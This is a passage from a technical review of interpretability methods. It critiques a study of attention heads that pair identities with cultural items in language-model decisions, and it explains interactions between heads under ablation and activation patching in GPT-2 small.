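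But neither control matches the amount of attention that the cut removes. The regression selected heads whose attention to the item differs between matches and mismatches, so the edge from R probably carries a lot of attention in these heads. The edge from U may carry less, and the edges in random heads may carry almost none. Floro and Benedetto don't report these weights. A stricter test would use heads that attend from R to the item just as strongly, but in both matches and mismatches. If cutting those edges did not change the pairing effect, general attention to the item could not explain the original result.

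### Which edges they cut in mismatch prompts

R doesn't appear in the mismatch prompts, and Floro and Benedetto don't say what they cut there. They may have cut the edge from its substitute, R′, or cut nothing.

If they cut nothing on the mismatch prompts, Mistral's mismatch score stayed at 6.43, and the match score must have risen to 6.43 − 2.64 = 3.79. The whole effect of 0.81 would then come from the match prompts, and the experiment would not really cross the state of the heads with the pairing. Any general effect of cutting an edge, such as making the model less likely to name people, would count as a loss of pairing. If they cut the edge from R′, any such effect would occur on both match and mismatch prompts, and would cancel if it were the same size on both.

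Publishing the four average scores after the knockout would help readers see which ones changed. Floro and Benedetto give separate match and mismatch scores only for the intact models. They propose that the heads detect a match and shift the model away from equal treatment. If so, the knockout should raise the match score and leave the mismatch score roughly unchanged, even with the edge from R′ cut.

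One of their results avoids this problem, because it uses only match prompts. They measured how much of the probability given to the two people goes to the related one:

$$P(R \mid \{a, b\}) = \frac{P(R)}{P(a) + P(b)}$$

In Mistral Instruct, the knockout lowered this share from 0.739 to 0.657, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The share also fell from 0.664 to 0.623 in Llama, from 0.733 to 0.701 in Nemo and from 0.599 to 0.583 in Gemma. Cutting the edge from U never lowered the share. These results are probably the study's best evidence that the heads link people to items, since a head that only made the model more willing to name *someone* would leave the share unchanged.

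### From instruct models back to base models

The knockout also weakened the pairing effect in all four base models, and Floro and Benedetto conclude that the mechanism forms before instruction tuning. The percentages are similar to those for the instruct models, but the effects are tiny. In Mistral's base version the loss is 0.0039, which changes the odds by about 0.4%. Floro and Benedetto did not run the random-head control on base models because the effects were too small for a sensitive comparison. The U control was significant only in Gemma.

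Direct questions provide better evidence for the claim. When Floro and Benedetto asked the base models which identity an item is associated with, the same knockout reduced the pairing effect by 19% to 42%. So the heads probably carry some of these associations before instruction tuning. It is harder to tell whether the base models use them to make decisions, because these models hardly make decisions at all.

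### Weakening and strengthening the edge

As well as cutting the edge, Floro and Benedetto varied the factor α in their dose-response formula, where 0 is the full knockout and 1 is the normal state. These are the changes in the pairing effect in the instruct models:

| α | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23% | −13% | −16% | −12% |
| 0.5 | −9% | −5% | −5% | −6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
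| 2 | +8% | +5% | +2% | +8% |
| 3 | +9% | +7% | −2% | +11% |

Restoring half of the edge's contribution restored at least half of the lost effect in every model, and the base models behaved similarly. When α exceeds 1, the gains shrink and Llama's reverses. Floro and Benedetto suggest that Llama's heads do more to retrieve associations than to apply them, so amplifying the heads doesn't help the decision. The reversal may instead occur because large values of α can give a head negative attention weights, in which case it may be weak evidence of what the heads normally do.

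They then applied the scaling while the instruct models answered the original N4 questions. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, first on the cultural questions and then on the neutral ones:

| α | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 / +0.1 | −2.3 / +0.3 | −3.5 / +1.2 | −2.2 / +0.1 |
| 2 | +2.6 / −0.4 | +2.1 / −0.3 | +1.3 / −1.0 | +1.6 / −0.6 |
| 3 | +2.4 / −0.8 | +2.2 / −0.8 | +1.3 / −1.7 | +2.2 / −0.6 |
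| 5 | +3.1 / −2.2 | +3.0 / −1.9 | +2.2 / −5.0 | +4.2 / −2.2 |

The heads therefore affect the models' answers as well as the underlying probabilities. At α = 5, the models also start to differentiate on questions about neutral items. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they prompted models to recognise group differences.

The gains are small for a set with so few scenarios. A rise of 1.3 points is 13 of 1,000 questions, and a typical scenario has more than 13 wordings, so a change on one scenario could produce the rise. Floro and Benedetto give no confidence intervals for these figures.

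The steering also depends on information that a deployed system wouldn't have. Someone has to specify the related identity before the program can strengthen the edge from it, and on the cultural questions this nearly supplies the answer. The neutral questions have no related identity, but the scaling changed some of those answers too, so the program must have scaled some identity's edge there. If it used whichever identity was in R's place, it may well have done the same in the mismatch prompts, which would make the knockout results easier to trust.

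### Adding feedforward neurons

The knockout leaves more than three-quarters of the pairing effect in place. To look for the source of part of this remainder, Floro and Benedetto examined neurons, the individual units of the feedforward networks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. They looked for neurons whose vectors raise the score of the related person's letter relative to the other person's, preferring those that do this on cultural prompts but not on neutral ones.

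The three interventions were replacing the outputs of the top 20 or 40 neurons with averages, cutting the edges in the selected heads, and doing both together. The table shows the change in the related person's share of the probability. The combined figures for Mistral and Nemo are calculated from the ratios in the last column.

| Model | Neurons | Edges only | Neurons only | Both | Both, as a share of the sum |
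|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 40 | −0.082 | −0.079 | about −0.14 | 87% |
| Llama | 20 | −0.041 | −0.023 | −0.057 | 89% |
| Nemo | 20 | −0.032 | −0.026 | about −0.05 | 92% |

Ablating the heads and neurons together had 1.4 to 1.7 times the effect of knocking out the heads alone, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. The shortfall is significant in Llama and Nemo and borderline in Mistral (p = 0.05). Floro and Benedetto infer that the heads and neurons partly use the same pathway. In Gemma, they found no neurons whose removal clearly lowered the share.

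They call this analysis exploratory, which seems fair. They held out half of the neutral prompts to check for side effects, but did not report a similar split for the cultural prompts. The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven, because the knockout blocks only one edge in each head, while the ablation replaces a neuron's whole output.

### The same pairs as a direct question

To vary the context, Floro and Benedetto turned each pair into a question about knowledge: which of these identities is most associated with the Holi festival? The third answer became "Neither is particularly associated". The identities and items stayed the same, and they calculated the score in the same way. These are the results for the instruct models:

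| Model | Pairing effect, decision | Pairing effect, direct question | Ratio | Picks related person, decision | Picks related person, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.45 | 12.31 | 3.6 | 27% | 85% |
| Gemma | 1.95 | 8.69 | 4.5 | 26% | 89% |
| Llama | 0.98 | 4.90 | 5.0 | 61% | 84% |
| Nemo | 0.91 | 4.57 | 5.0 | 71% | 93% |

The ratios for the base models ranged from 3.3 to 6. Floro and Benedetto summarise this as models knowing three to six times more than they act upon, which is a loose reading of a ratio between log-odds. Nemo has one of the highest ratios in the table but the smallest gap in behaviour, at 22 percentage points, while Mistral has the lowest ratio and a gap of 58 points. The gap in behaviour is better evidence that models often don't use an association they have.

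Gemma is the oddest case. When it named someone in a decision, it chose the related person only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance, compared with 95% on direct questions. Questions like the one about the war bonnet could explain some of this, because the right answer to them in N4 is the unrelated person. But the other three instruct models chose the related person in 74% to 86% of such decisions, so Gemma seems different.

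The answers to the mismatched direct questions also give some reason to doubt that the identities and items were all unrelated. The right answer to every one of these questions was "neither", but the instruct models gave it on only 38% (Nemo) to 73% (Llama) of prompts. Some of the identities may have had a real tie to the item, or the models may have been biased against answering "neither".

### Why models might not use what they know

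Floro and Benedetto conclude that the bottleneck is in using cultural knowledge. They connect this with *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, in which Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found that models give more culturally specific responses when the prompt states the cultural context. Both results suggest that cultural knowledge can be present in a model without affecting its answer.

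But a model could also encode that Feng Shui is Chinese and treat that as a poor reason to choose a speaker, in which case it hasn't failed to use the information. The direct question can't distinguish these explanations because it removes the scenario, changes what the model has to judge, and rewords the third answer all at once.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had models judge whether a question calls for treating groups differently before answering it. On N4, nine of ten models were better at recognising when to differentiate with this method than when they answered directly, reviewed a first answer or read definitions of the two principles. This fits the idea that models have the relevant knowledge but often don't apply it. It doesn't show that the failure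 occurs in the heads found by Floro and Benedetto.

### Do the heads serve decisions or knowledge?

The same knockout weakened the pairing effect in both contexts. Floro and Benedetto report the losses on direct questions as percentages, and multiplying these by the original effects gives the losses in log-odds:

| Instruct model | Loss, decision | Loss, direct question | Share lost, decision | Share lost, direct question |
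|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.81 | 3.27 | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 0.42 | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Llama | 0.16 | 1.52 | 16.4% | 31.1% |
| Nemo | 0.11 | 0.56 | 12.3% | 12.3% |

Floro and Benedetto read Gemma as the one case in which the knockout affects the decision more than retrieval. This is true in percentages, but in log-odds the loss is smaller in decisions (about 0.26) than in direct questions (about 0.42). They don't test the difference between contexts on either scale, though they do describe the ratio of the percentages as only indicative.

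Head 16.15 in Gemma is a better candidate for a role in decisions. Adding it to a knockout of the other two heads increased the loss from 10.1% to 13.2% in decisions but only from 4.5% to 4.8% in direct questions. In log-odds, these increases are about 0.06 and 0.03, so the head's effect is larger in decisions on both scales. Both log-odds increases are small, though, and the 0.03 difference between them needs a separate test.

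Llama's head 11.14 affects direct questions more than decisions. Floro and Benedetto found it when they repeated their search on the direct questions, which also returned Llama's two original heads. Adding head 11.14 to the knockout raised the loss on direct questions from 31.1% to 43.5%, and the loss in decisions from 16.4% to 19.8%. The search found no separate set of knowledge heads in any model, which suggests that the two tasks share most of the heads that this method can find.

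### The authors' caveats

Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that they chose the heads because they distinguished matches from mismatches, and then tested them on the same distinction. They reply that random heads had no comparable effect and that the regression never optimised for the difference between cutting R's edge and cutting U's.

These are reasonable replies. Selecting heads by their attention and testing them by their effect on the answer is also much safer than choosing the heads with the largest knockout effects and reporting those same effects. But the selection and the knockout used the same 66 items, so a head that responds to quirks of those items could pass both steps. Selecting on half of the items and testing on the other half would have addressed this with little extra work. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models respond to cultural norms stated in a prompt, chose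 eight heads using separate records and a different measure. In one comparison, blocking a contradictory norm in those heads raised the score for resisting it from 14.2 to 23.5, while blocking it in eight random heads lowered the score to 13.0.

The equal-treatment answer is always option (c), so a preference for (c) that varies with the prompt may not cancel out. Floro and Benedetto argue that position bias can't explain the gap between knowledge and decisions, because the direct questions use the same layout. That claim is too strong, since a model may rely more on position when it is unsure, and it may be less sure about a decision than about a fact. The related person's share of the probability is again the safer measure, because it leaves out (c) and the related person is randomly placed under (a) or (b).

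Finally, Floro and Benedetto describe the loss of 9% to 23% as a lower bound on the heads' involvement, partly because later layers may compensate for the missing edges through self-repair. This could hide part of the effect, but other features of the experiment could exaggerate it, such as the extra attention that a knockout sends to other tokens, or a failure to cut any edge in the mismatch prompts. The percentages are better read as the effect of this particular intervention than as a lower bound. The researchers suggest path patching as the next step, which replaces what one component sends to another along a chosen route and would measure the heads' direct contribution.

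## Treating several heads as factors

If later components can partly make up for a missing head, the damage from ablating that head depends on which other heads are working. A researcher can measure this dependence by making each head a separate factor and ablating heads in combination.

### Two heads, each on or off

Suppose that heads F and G together contribute 1.0 of the pairing effect of 1.4 in the radio example. They could share this work in at least three ways. The invented numbers below are the pairing effects that remain:

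| Heads working | Additive | Redundant | Mutually dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| F only | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| G only | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ablating both heads lowers the outcome by 1.0 in every column, but ablating F alone lowers it by 0.5, 0 or 1.0, depending on the column. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time will therefore miss both redundant heads and will attribute a total effect of 2.0 to the two dependent heads, twice the effect of ablating them together.

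The interaction between the heads is the joint loss minus the sum of the two single losses:

| | Additive | Redundant | Mutually dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without F | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Loss without G | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Loss without both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Main effect of F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The main effect of F, averaged over G's two states, is 0.5 in all three columns. Averaging avoids missing F or counting it twice, but the researcher needs the interaction to distinguish the columns.

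Each pairing effect is calculated from a 2×2 set of prompts. Testing two heads, each with two settings, means running all four prompts under all four combinations of settings, which takes 16 cells. The controls must also be pairs of heads.

### Four runs for each head

Activation patching has a similar problem even with a single head, because the rest of the model acts as the second factor. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, using the task about Anna and Tom. Their *clean* prompts were like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Each *corrupted* prompt kept the template but used three new names, as in "When Lucy and Mark went to the park, Paul gave a book to". The outcome, $Y$, was Anna's lead, the score of "Anna" minus the score of "Tom", which equals the log-odds of Anna over Tom.

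Crossing the prompt with the source of the head's output gives four runs:

| | Head's output from the clean prompt | Head's output from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the clean prompt | $Y_{CC}$ (nothing patched) | $Y_{CX}$ |
| Model runs on the corrupted prompt | $Y_{XC}$ | $Y_{XX}$ (nothing patched) |

Researchers can patch in either direction. *Noising*, the more common choice, inserts the corrupted output into the clean run and measures the loss. *Denoising* inserts the clean output into the corrupted run and measures the gain. In the language of causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, noising measures the *natural indirect effect* (NIE) and denoising the *pure indirect effect* (PIE):

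$$\text{NIE} = Y_{CC} - Y_{CX} \qquad \text{PIE} = Y_{XC} - Y_{XX}$$

Both are effects of the same head. They differ only in which prompt the rest of the model is processing, so subtracting one from the other gives the interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{CC} - Y_{CX} - Y_{XC} + Y_{XX}$$

This is the same difference of differences as in the tomato example, with the head in place of the fertiliser and the rest of the model in place of the water.

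The interaction can be very large. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (L9H9 for short) is a name mover, which copies the right name to the end of the sentence. Its PIE is 2.575 and its INT is −2.281, so

$$\text{NIE} = 2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294$$

Adding L9H9's clean output to a corrupted run (denoising) multiplies the odds of Anna over Tom by about 13, while removing it from a clean run (noising) divides those odds by only 1.3. Of the 144 heads, L9H9 ranks first in importance by denoising and twelfth by noising. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, because replacing its output in the clean run raises Anna's lead by 0.473. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that L9H6 hinders the task.

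### What the signs mean

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared these measures with the roles that Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out for 26 heads in 2023. They found three broad patterns, which the following heads illustrate:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
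| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

**Backup compensation** combines a positive PIE with a negative INT. The head can have a large effect alone but adds less when the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt. Name movers and most backup name movers fit this pattern, which resembles the redundant column for F and G.

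**Context-specific heads** have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. They contribute only when other parts of the model are also processing the clean prompt. Duplicate-token heads, which detect that a word has appeared before, are in this group. S-inhibition heads are similar, although some have a slightly larger PIE. The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. These heads help the name movers attend to Anna rather than Tom, but the corrupted prompt mentions neither, so the name movers have no "Anna" to copy. L9H9 still has an effect in the same test because its output already contains information about the name.

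**Harmful heads** have a negative PIE and a positive INT. The two negative name movers push the model towards the wrong name, but they do less harm when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head by average NIE and again by average PIE to see how much the direction of patching matters overall. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

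| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Anna and Tom, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Anna and Tom, new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Anna and Tom, new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

(In the later-year task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32.)

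The rankings agree best when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the head. The matrix $\bar{H}$ measures the curvature of the later layers' response between the four runs. The interaction is zero if any of these three is zero.

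Suppose the head and the rest of the model each add 2 to a total, and the later layers cap that total at 2. Restoring the head alone raises the output by 2, so PIE is 2. Removing it from the intact model changes nothing, so NIE is 0 and INT is −2. If the later layers responded linearly to the total, PIE and NIE would both be 2.

The number of changed words is a poor guide to how far apart two prompts are inside the model, which is the distance that matters. In the later-year task, the corrupted prompt only replaces the last two digits of the first year with 01, yet the correlation is close to the one for prompts with three new names.

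Choosing very similar prompts could reduce the interactions, but it can also hide heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped Anna and Tom, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by NIE. One of them, L5H5, had ranked second when they used three new names instead. This is probably because the swapped prompt also repeats a name, so patching no longer removes the signal that a name was repeated.

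Artificial test models can hide the problem as well. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs rather than trained. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. A method can therefore do well on these models without being able to handle redundant heads.

### Interactions between pairs of heads

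INT measures how a head interacts with everything else at once. To find out *which* heads it interacts with, the researcher has to ablate pairs. The cross-interaction, xINT, is the joint loss minus the two single losses, as in the example with F and G:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{NIE}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

Redundancy makes INT negative but xINT positive because the two measures subtract in opposite directions. INT is the head's effect with the rest of the model on the clean prompt minus its effect with the rest on the corrupted prompt. xINT is the head's effect with its partner ablated minus its effect with its partner intact.

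L8H6 and L5H5 are an example of a dependent pair. Ablating L8H6 alone lowers Anna's lead by 1.214, and ablating L5H5 alone lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so ablating both lowers the lead by 1.793 instead of the sum, 2.296. L5H5 supplies information that L8H6 uses, so the two single ablations count some of the same loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions in all 36 pairs that combined an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate-token or previous-token head.

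The pairs also cast doubt on the name "backup". Kevin Wang and colleagues chose eight backup heads by their effects after the three name movers were removed, and described four of the eight as behaving like name movers. All four have a negative INT, but the effects of three of them barely change when all the name movers are missing (xINT is at most 0.02 in size). L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, yet its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 without them. A head's INT therefore doesn't show whether it backs up a particular group.

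The largest response comes from L10H7, a negative name mover outside the backup group. It normally lowers Anna's lead by 1.25, but with the name movers ablated, it raises the lead by 0.27. That change of about 1.5 exceeds the sum of the name movers' cross-interactions with all eight backups, which is about 1.1. Some of the apparent repair therefore comes from L10H7 no longer lowering the lead.

L10H7 also shows that a positive xINT doesn't always mean two heads are substitutes. Its cross-interaction with L8H6 is +0.630, but this is because removing L8H6 changes the effect of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62, so L10H7 does about half as much harm. The researcher needs to look at the single effects as well as the interaction.

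The same test works for other components. In the later-year task, ablating the feedforward network in GPT-2 small's second layer lowered performance by 0.374, and ablating the third layer's lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the third layer's network partly compensates for its neighbours on both sides. Earlier work had described the first few feedforward networks mostly as a chain, which would make every interaction between them negative.

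### When ablating more heads costs less

Interactions among large groups can reverse the expected order of results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 in the Anna-and-Tom circuit and the 118 outside it, and replaced each group's outputs with those from the corrupted prompt. These are the losses in Anna's lead:

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
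|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Ablating all 144 heads does less damage than ablating only the 26 in the circuit. This held on 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a few unusual prompts do not explain it. The other heads add 1.44 to Anna's lead over Tom when the circuit is working, but reduce it by about 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

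A common test of a proposed circuit, called faithfulness, is to ablate everything *outside* the circuit and check how much of the behaviour survives. This test gives the loss of 1.44, but it can't show that the discarded heads oppose the right answer once the circuit is gone. Ablating only the circuit gives a loss of 4.75, which overstates what the circuit adds when the other heads are already ablated. That contribution is only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24.

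### Finding the backups

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer could cause another to compensate, a form of self-repair they called the Hydra effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this behaviour to find backup heads. It first ablates the heads already known to do a job, then looks for other heads that have become more important.

In the Anna-and-Tom task, setting the three name movers to zero lowered the lead by only 0.28. The three name movers and eight documented backups would together cost 0.67 if their single effects added up. Ablating all eleven cost 1.30. With the two groups as factors, the right name's lead was:

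| | Backups intact | Backups ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers intact | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| Name movers ablated | 2.29 | 1.27 |

The backup heads contribute 0.30 when the name movers work and 1.02 when they don't, a difference that testing either group alone could not have shown.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, the method gives every remaining head $u$ a score for the growth in its importance:

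$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid \text{name movers ablated}) - E(u \mid \text{name movers intact})$$

$E$ measures how far ablating the head moves the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The subtraction excludes heads that were important all along. The resulting difference combines the head's interactions with each name mover, each pair of them and all three, without separating them.

The score ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for single ablations and 66.5% for the best of the other methods that used only the intact model. The top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups. The score's accuracy depended on which heads the study ablated first. The study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Starting from those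 sets, the score ranked a backup higher only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The backup labels came from ablating the name movers, which may favour a method that does the same. The study therefore used a second list of five dormant heads, chosen only by their attention, what they copied and their small direct effects in the intact model. The score ranked these heads ahead of others 98.3% of the time, so how the labels were made does not explain its success.

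Another possible explanation is that ablation changes the scale of the residual stream. Transformers rescale their vectors before each attention block and feedforward network, so removing one head can amplify the others without any of them taking over its function. When the study held this rescaling fixed, the documented backup heads still showed about 81% of their growth in importance.

The documented backups are still only part of the story. The table shows how much each group added directly to the right name's lead:

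| Heads | Before ablating the name movers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained about 1.1, and the other heads gained about 1.2. *Conditional Co-Ablation* credits the documented backups with the repair, but by this measure they supplied slightly less than half of it. The change in the other heads is consistent with the result for L10H7, though the two studies ablated heads in different ways and their numbers are not directly comparable.

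A freezing test also suggests that heads outside the documented group respond to ablation. With the name movers ablated, the study held selected heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they could not respond. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered it by 0.90, although only four of them were documented backups. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the results varied widely.

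Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the growth score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve combinations of task wording and ablated heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating heads chosen by the score alongside the main induction heads always did more damage than adding random heads instead. It did more damage than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. The method seems useful for making a shortlist of heads, which the researcher still has to test.

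### Joint ablations on a different scale

Whether two heads interact can also depend on how the researcher measures damage. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ablated pairs of heads in Gemma 2 9B while the model played personas who agree with others too readily, one for the sake of harmony, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. The outcome was the KL divergence, which measures how far an ablation moves the model's next-token probabilities from those of an intact run.

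For the harmony-seeking persona, ablating heads 9 and 3 in layer 22 together produced a divergence 1.74 times the sum of those from ablating each alone. For heads 10 and 11 in the same layer, the ratio was 0.235. Jain and colleagues call the first pair "synergistic" and the second "strongly redundant", so "redundant" here means that the joint effect is smaller than the sum. The backup heads show the opposite pattern, with joint damage greater than the sum, because each group can cover for the other.

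More importantly, neither ratio shows an interaction in log-odds. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the *square* of the change in the scores, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows in deriving its own measure. Suppose that two ablations shift the scores by the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, and that ablating both heads shifts them by exactly $v_1 + v_2$. With lengths measured on the scale that KL divergence implies, the ratio is

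$$\frac{\lVert v_1 + v_2 \rVert^2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert v_2 \rVert^2} = 1 + \frac{2\, v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert v_2 \rVert^2}$$

Two equal shifts in the same direction give a ratio of 2, because doubling the shift quadruples the divergence. Two equal and opposite shifts cancel, giving a ratio of 0. Additive heads can therefore produce any ratio between 0 and 2, and all six pairs that Jain and colleagues report fall between 0.161 and 1.740. The "synergistic" heads may simply push the scores in similar directions and the "redundant" ones in opposite directions. Measuring the joint loss in log-odds, or comparing the joint shift with $v_1 + v_2$ directly, would show whether the heads interact.

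Floro and Benedetto also found that ablating heads and neurons together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, but they measured a share of probability, so the squaring problem does not apply.

### How many combinations to test

Each additional head doubles the number of combinations. These are the numbers of model states, each of which the researcher has to run on every prompt:

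| Heads | All combinations | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |
| 26 | 67,108,864 | 325 |
| 144 | about 2 × 10⁴³ | 10,296 |

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible. The pairs, the 144 single ablations and the intact model make 10,441 states, which take 626,460 runs on the block of 60 radio prompts. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and so 523,776 pairs, and each run takes much longer.

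If the researcher already knows one group of important heads, conditional ablation requires far fewer ablation states. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested each of its 141 candidates once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated, then added one state with only the name movers ablated, for a total of 283. Pairing every candidate with each name mover separately would have taken 567.

#### Running only part of the design

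A *fractional factorial* tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Three heads have eight combinations, but four can be enough to estimate three main effects. Suppose that F and G are redundant and a third head, H, has no effect at all:

| F | G | H | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 1.4 |
| On | Off | Off | 1.4 |
| Off | On | Off | 1.4 |
| Off | Off | On | 0.4 |

Each head is on in two runs and off in two. The estimated effect of H is the average with H on minus the average with H off:

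$$\frac{1.4 + 0.4}{2} - \frac{1.4 + 1.4}{2} = -0.5$$

H appears harmful even though it does nothing. In this design, H is on exactly when F and G are in the same state, so comparing the runs with H on to those with H off also compares the runs where F and G match to those where they differ. That second comparison measures the interaction between F and G. The main effect of H is therefore *aliased* with that interaction, meaning that no analysis of these four runs can separate the two.

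The other four combinations give H an effect of +0.5. Running both halves gives the correct effect of 0, but requires the full design.

Fractional designs save work when interactions are small, but the results from GPT-2 suggest that two-way interactions between heads often aren't. A safer design aliases the effects of single heads and pairs only with interactions among three or more heads. For five heads, this takes 16 combinations instead of 32. For eight heads, 16 combinations can keep the effects of single heads separate from those of pairs, but the effects of some pairs are aliased with one another.

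Limited evidence suggests that ignoring the higher interactions can be reasonable. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* summed only the two-way interactions between each candidate and the three name movers, it ranked a backup ahead 92.7% of the time, nearly as often as with the full score (94.1%). This result comes from one small circuit, though, and interactions among larger groups might matter more.

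Fractional designs also ablate about half of the chosen heads in a typical run. That may be harmless with five heads out of 144, but a design with 100 heads would mostly measure a badly damaged model, so these designs are better suited to testing a shortlist than to a first search.

#### Grouping heads by role

Treating whole groups of heads as factors reduces the number of combinations further. The name movers, backup name movers, S-inhibition heads and negative name movers would make four factors with 16 combinations, few enough to test on every cell of a square.

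Heads within a group may cancel each other's effects. L11H2 belongs to the documented backups but lowers Anna's lead by 0.36 in the intact model, while most of the others raise it. Once the name movers are removed, L11H2 raises the lead by 0.24. A group total would hide this reversal, so the researcher should also test the members one at a time, with and without the name movers. The researcher should choose groups using separate evidence, such as attention patterns on other prompts. Choosing groups because they interact strongly and then testing the same interaction would repeat the selection problem that arises with single heads.

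#### Learning which heads to switch off

A researcher can also let an optimiser search the combinations. Each head gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and the optimiser adjusts all the gates together while the model's own weights stay fixed. Causal head gating, a method from 2025, fits the gates twice, once with a small reward for opening them and once with a small reward for closing them. A gate that stays open both times suggests that the head helps with the task, and one that stays closed both times suggests that the head interferes with it. If a gate opens when opening is rewarded and closes when closing is rewarded, the task probably doesn't need the head.

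Redundant heads are a problem here as well, because with a reward for closing gates, the optimiser would keep either F or G open and close the other. One head would then look necessary and the other irrelevant, and the choice between them could depend on the starting values. Repeating the fit from several starting points would help reveal such pairs, which the researcher could then test with the four combinations in the first table.

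### Removing interactions or interpreting them

Even if interactions distort the ranking of heads, using denoising to remove them creates different errors. Denoising appears to remove interactions, since PIE is NIE without INT. The Anna-and-Tom circuit has nine induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. All nine are in the top 26 when heads are ranked by NIE, but only L5H5 is when they are ranked by PIE. A circuit built from the PIE ranking would contain name movers but almost none of the heads that detect the repeated name.

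Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret interactions instead of trying to eliminate them, as epidemiologists often do. They cite a study in which drinking alcohol was associated with more *H. pylori* infection in younger people and less in older ones. An average over both groups would describe neither well.

Measuring the interaction takes little compute. The two unpatched runs are the same for every head, so calculating NIE, PIE and INT for all 144 heads takes 290 runs per pair of prompts, compared with 146 for NIE alone. If NIE and PIE are similar, the researcher can report one effect with more confidence. If they differ, the better measure depends on the question. NIE shows how much worse the model does without the head on a prompt it is otherwise processing normally, and PIE shows what effect the head's output has without the usual contribution from the rest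 of the model.

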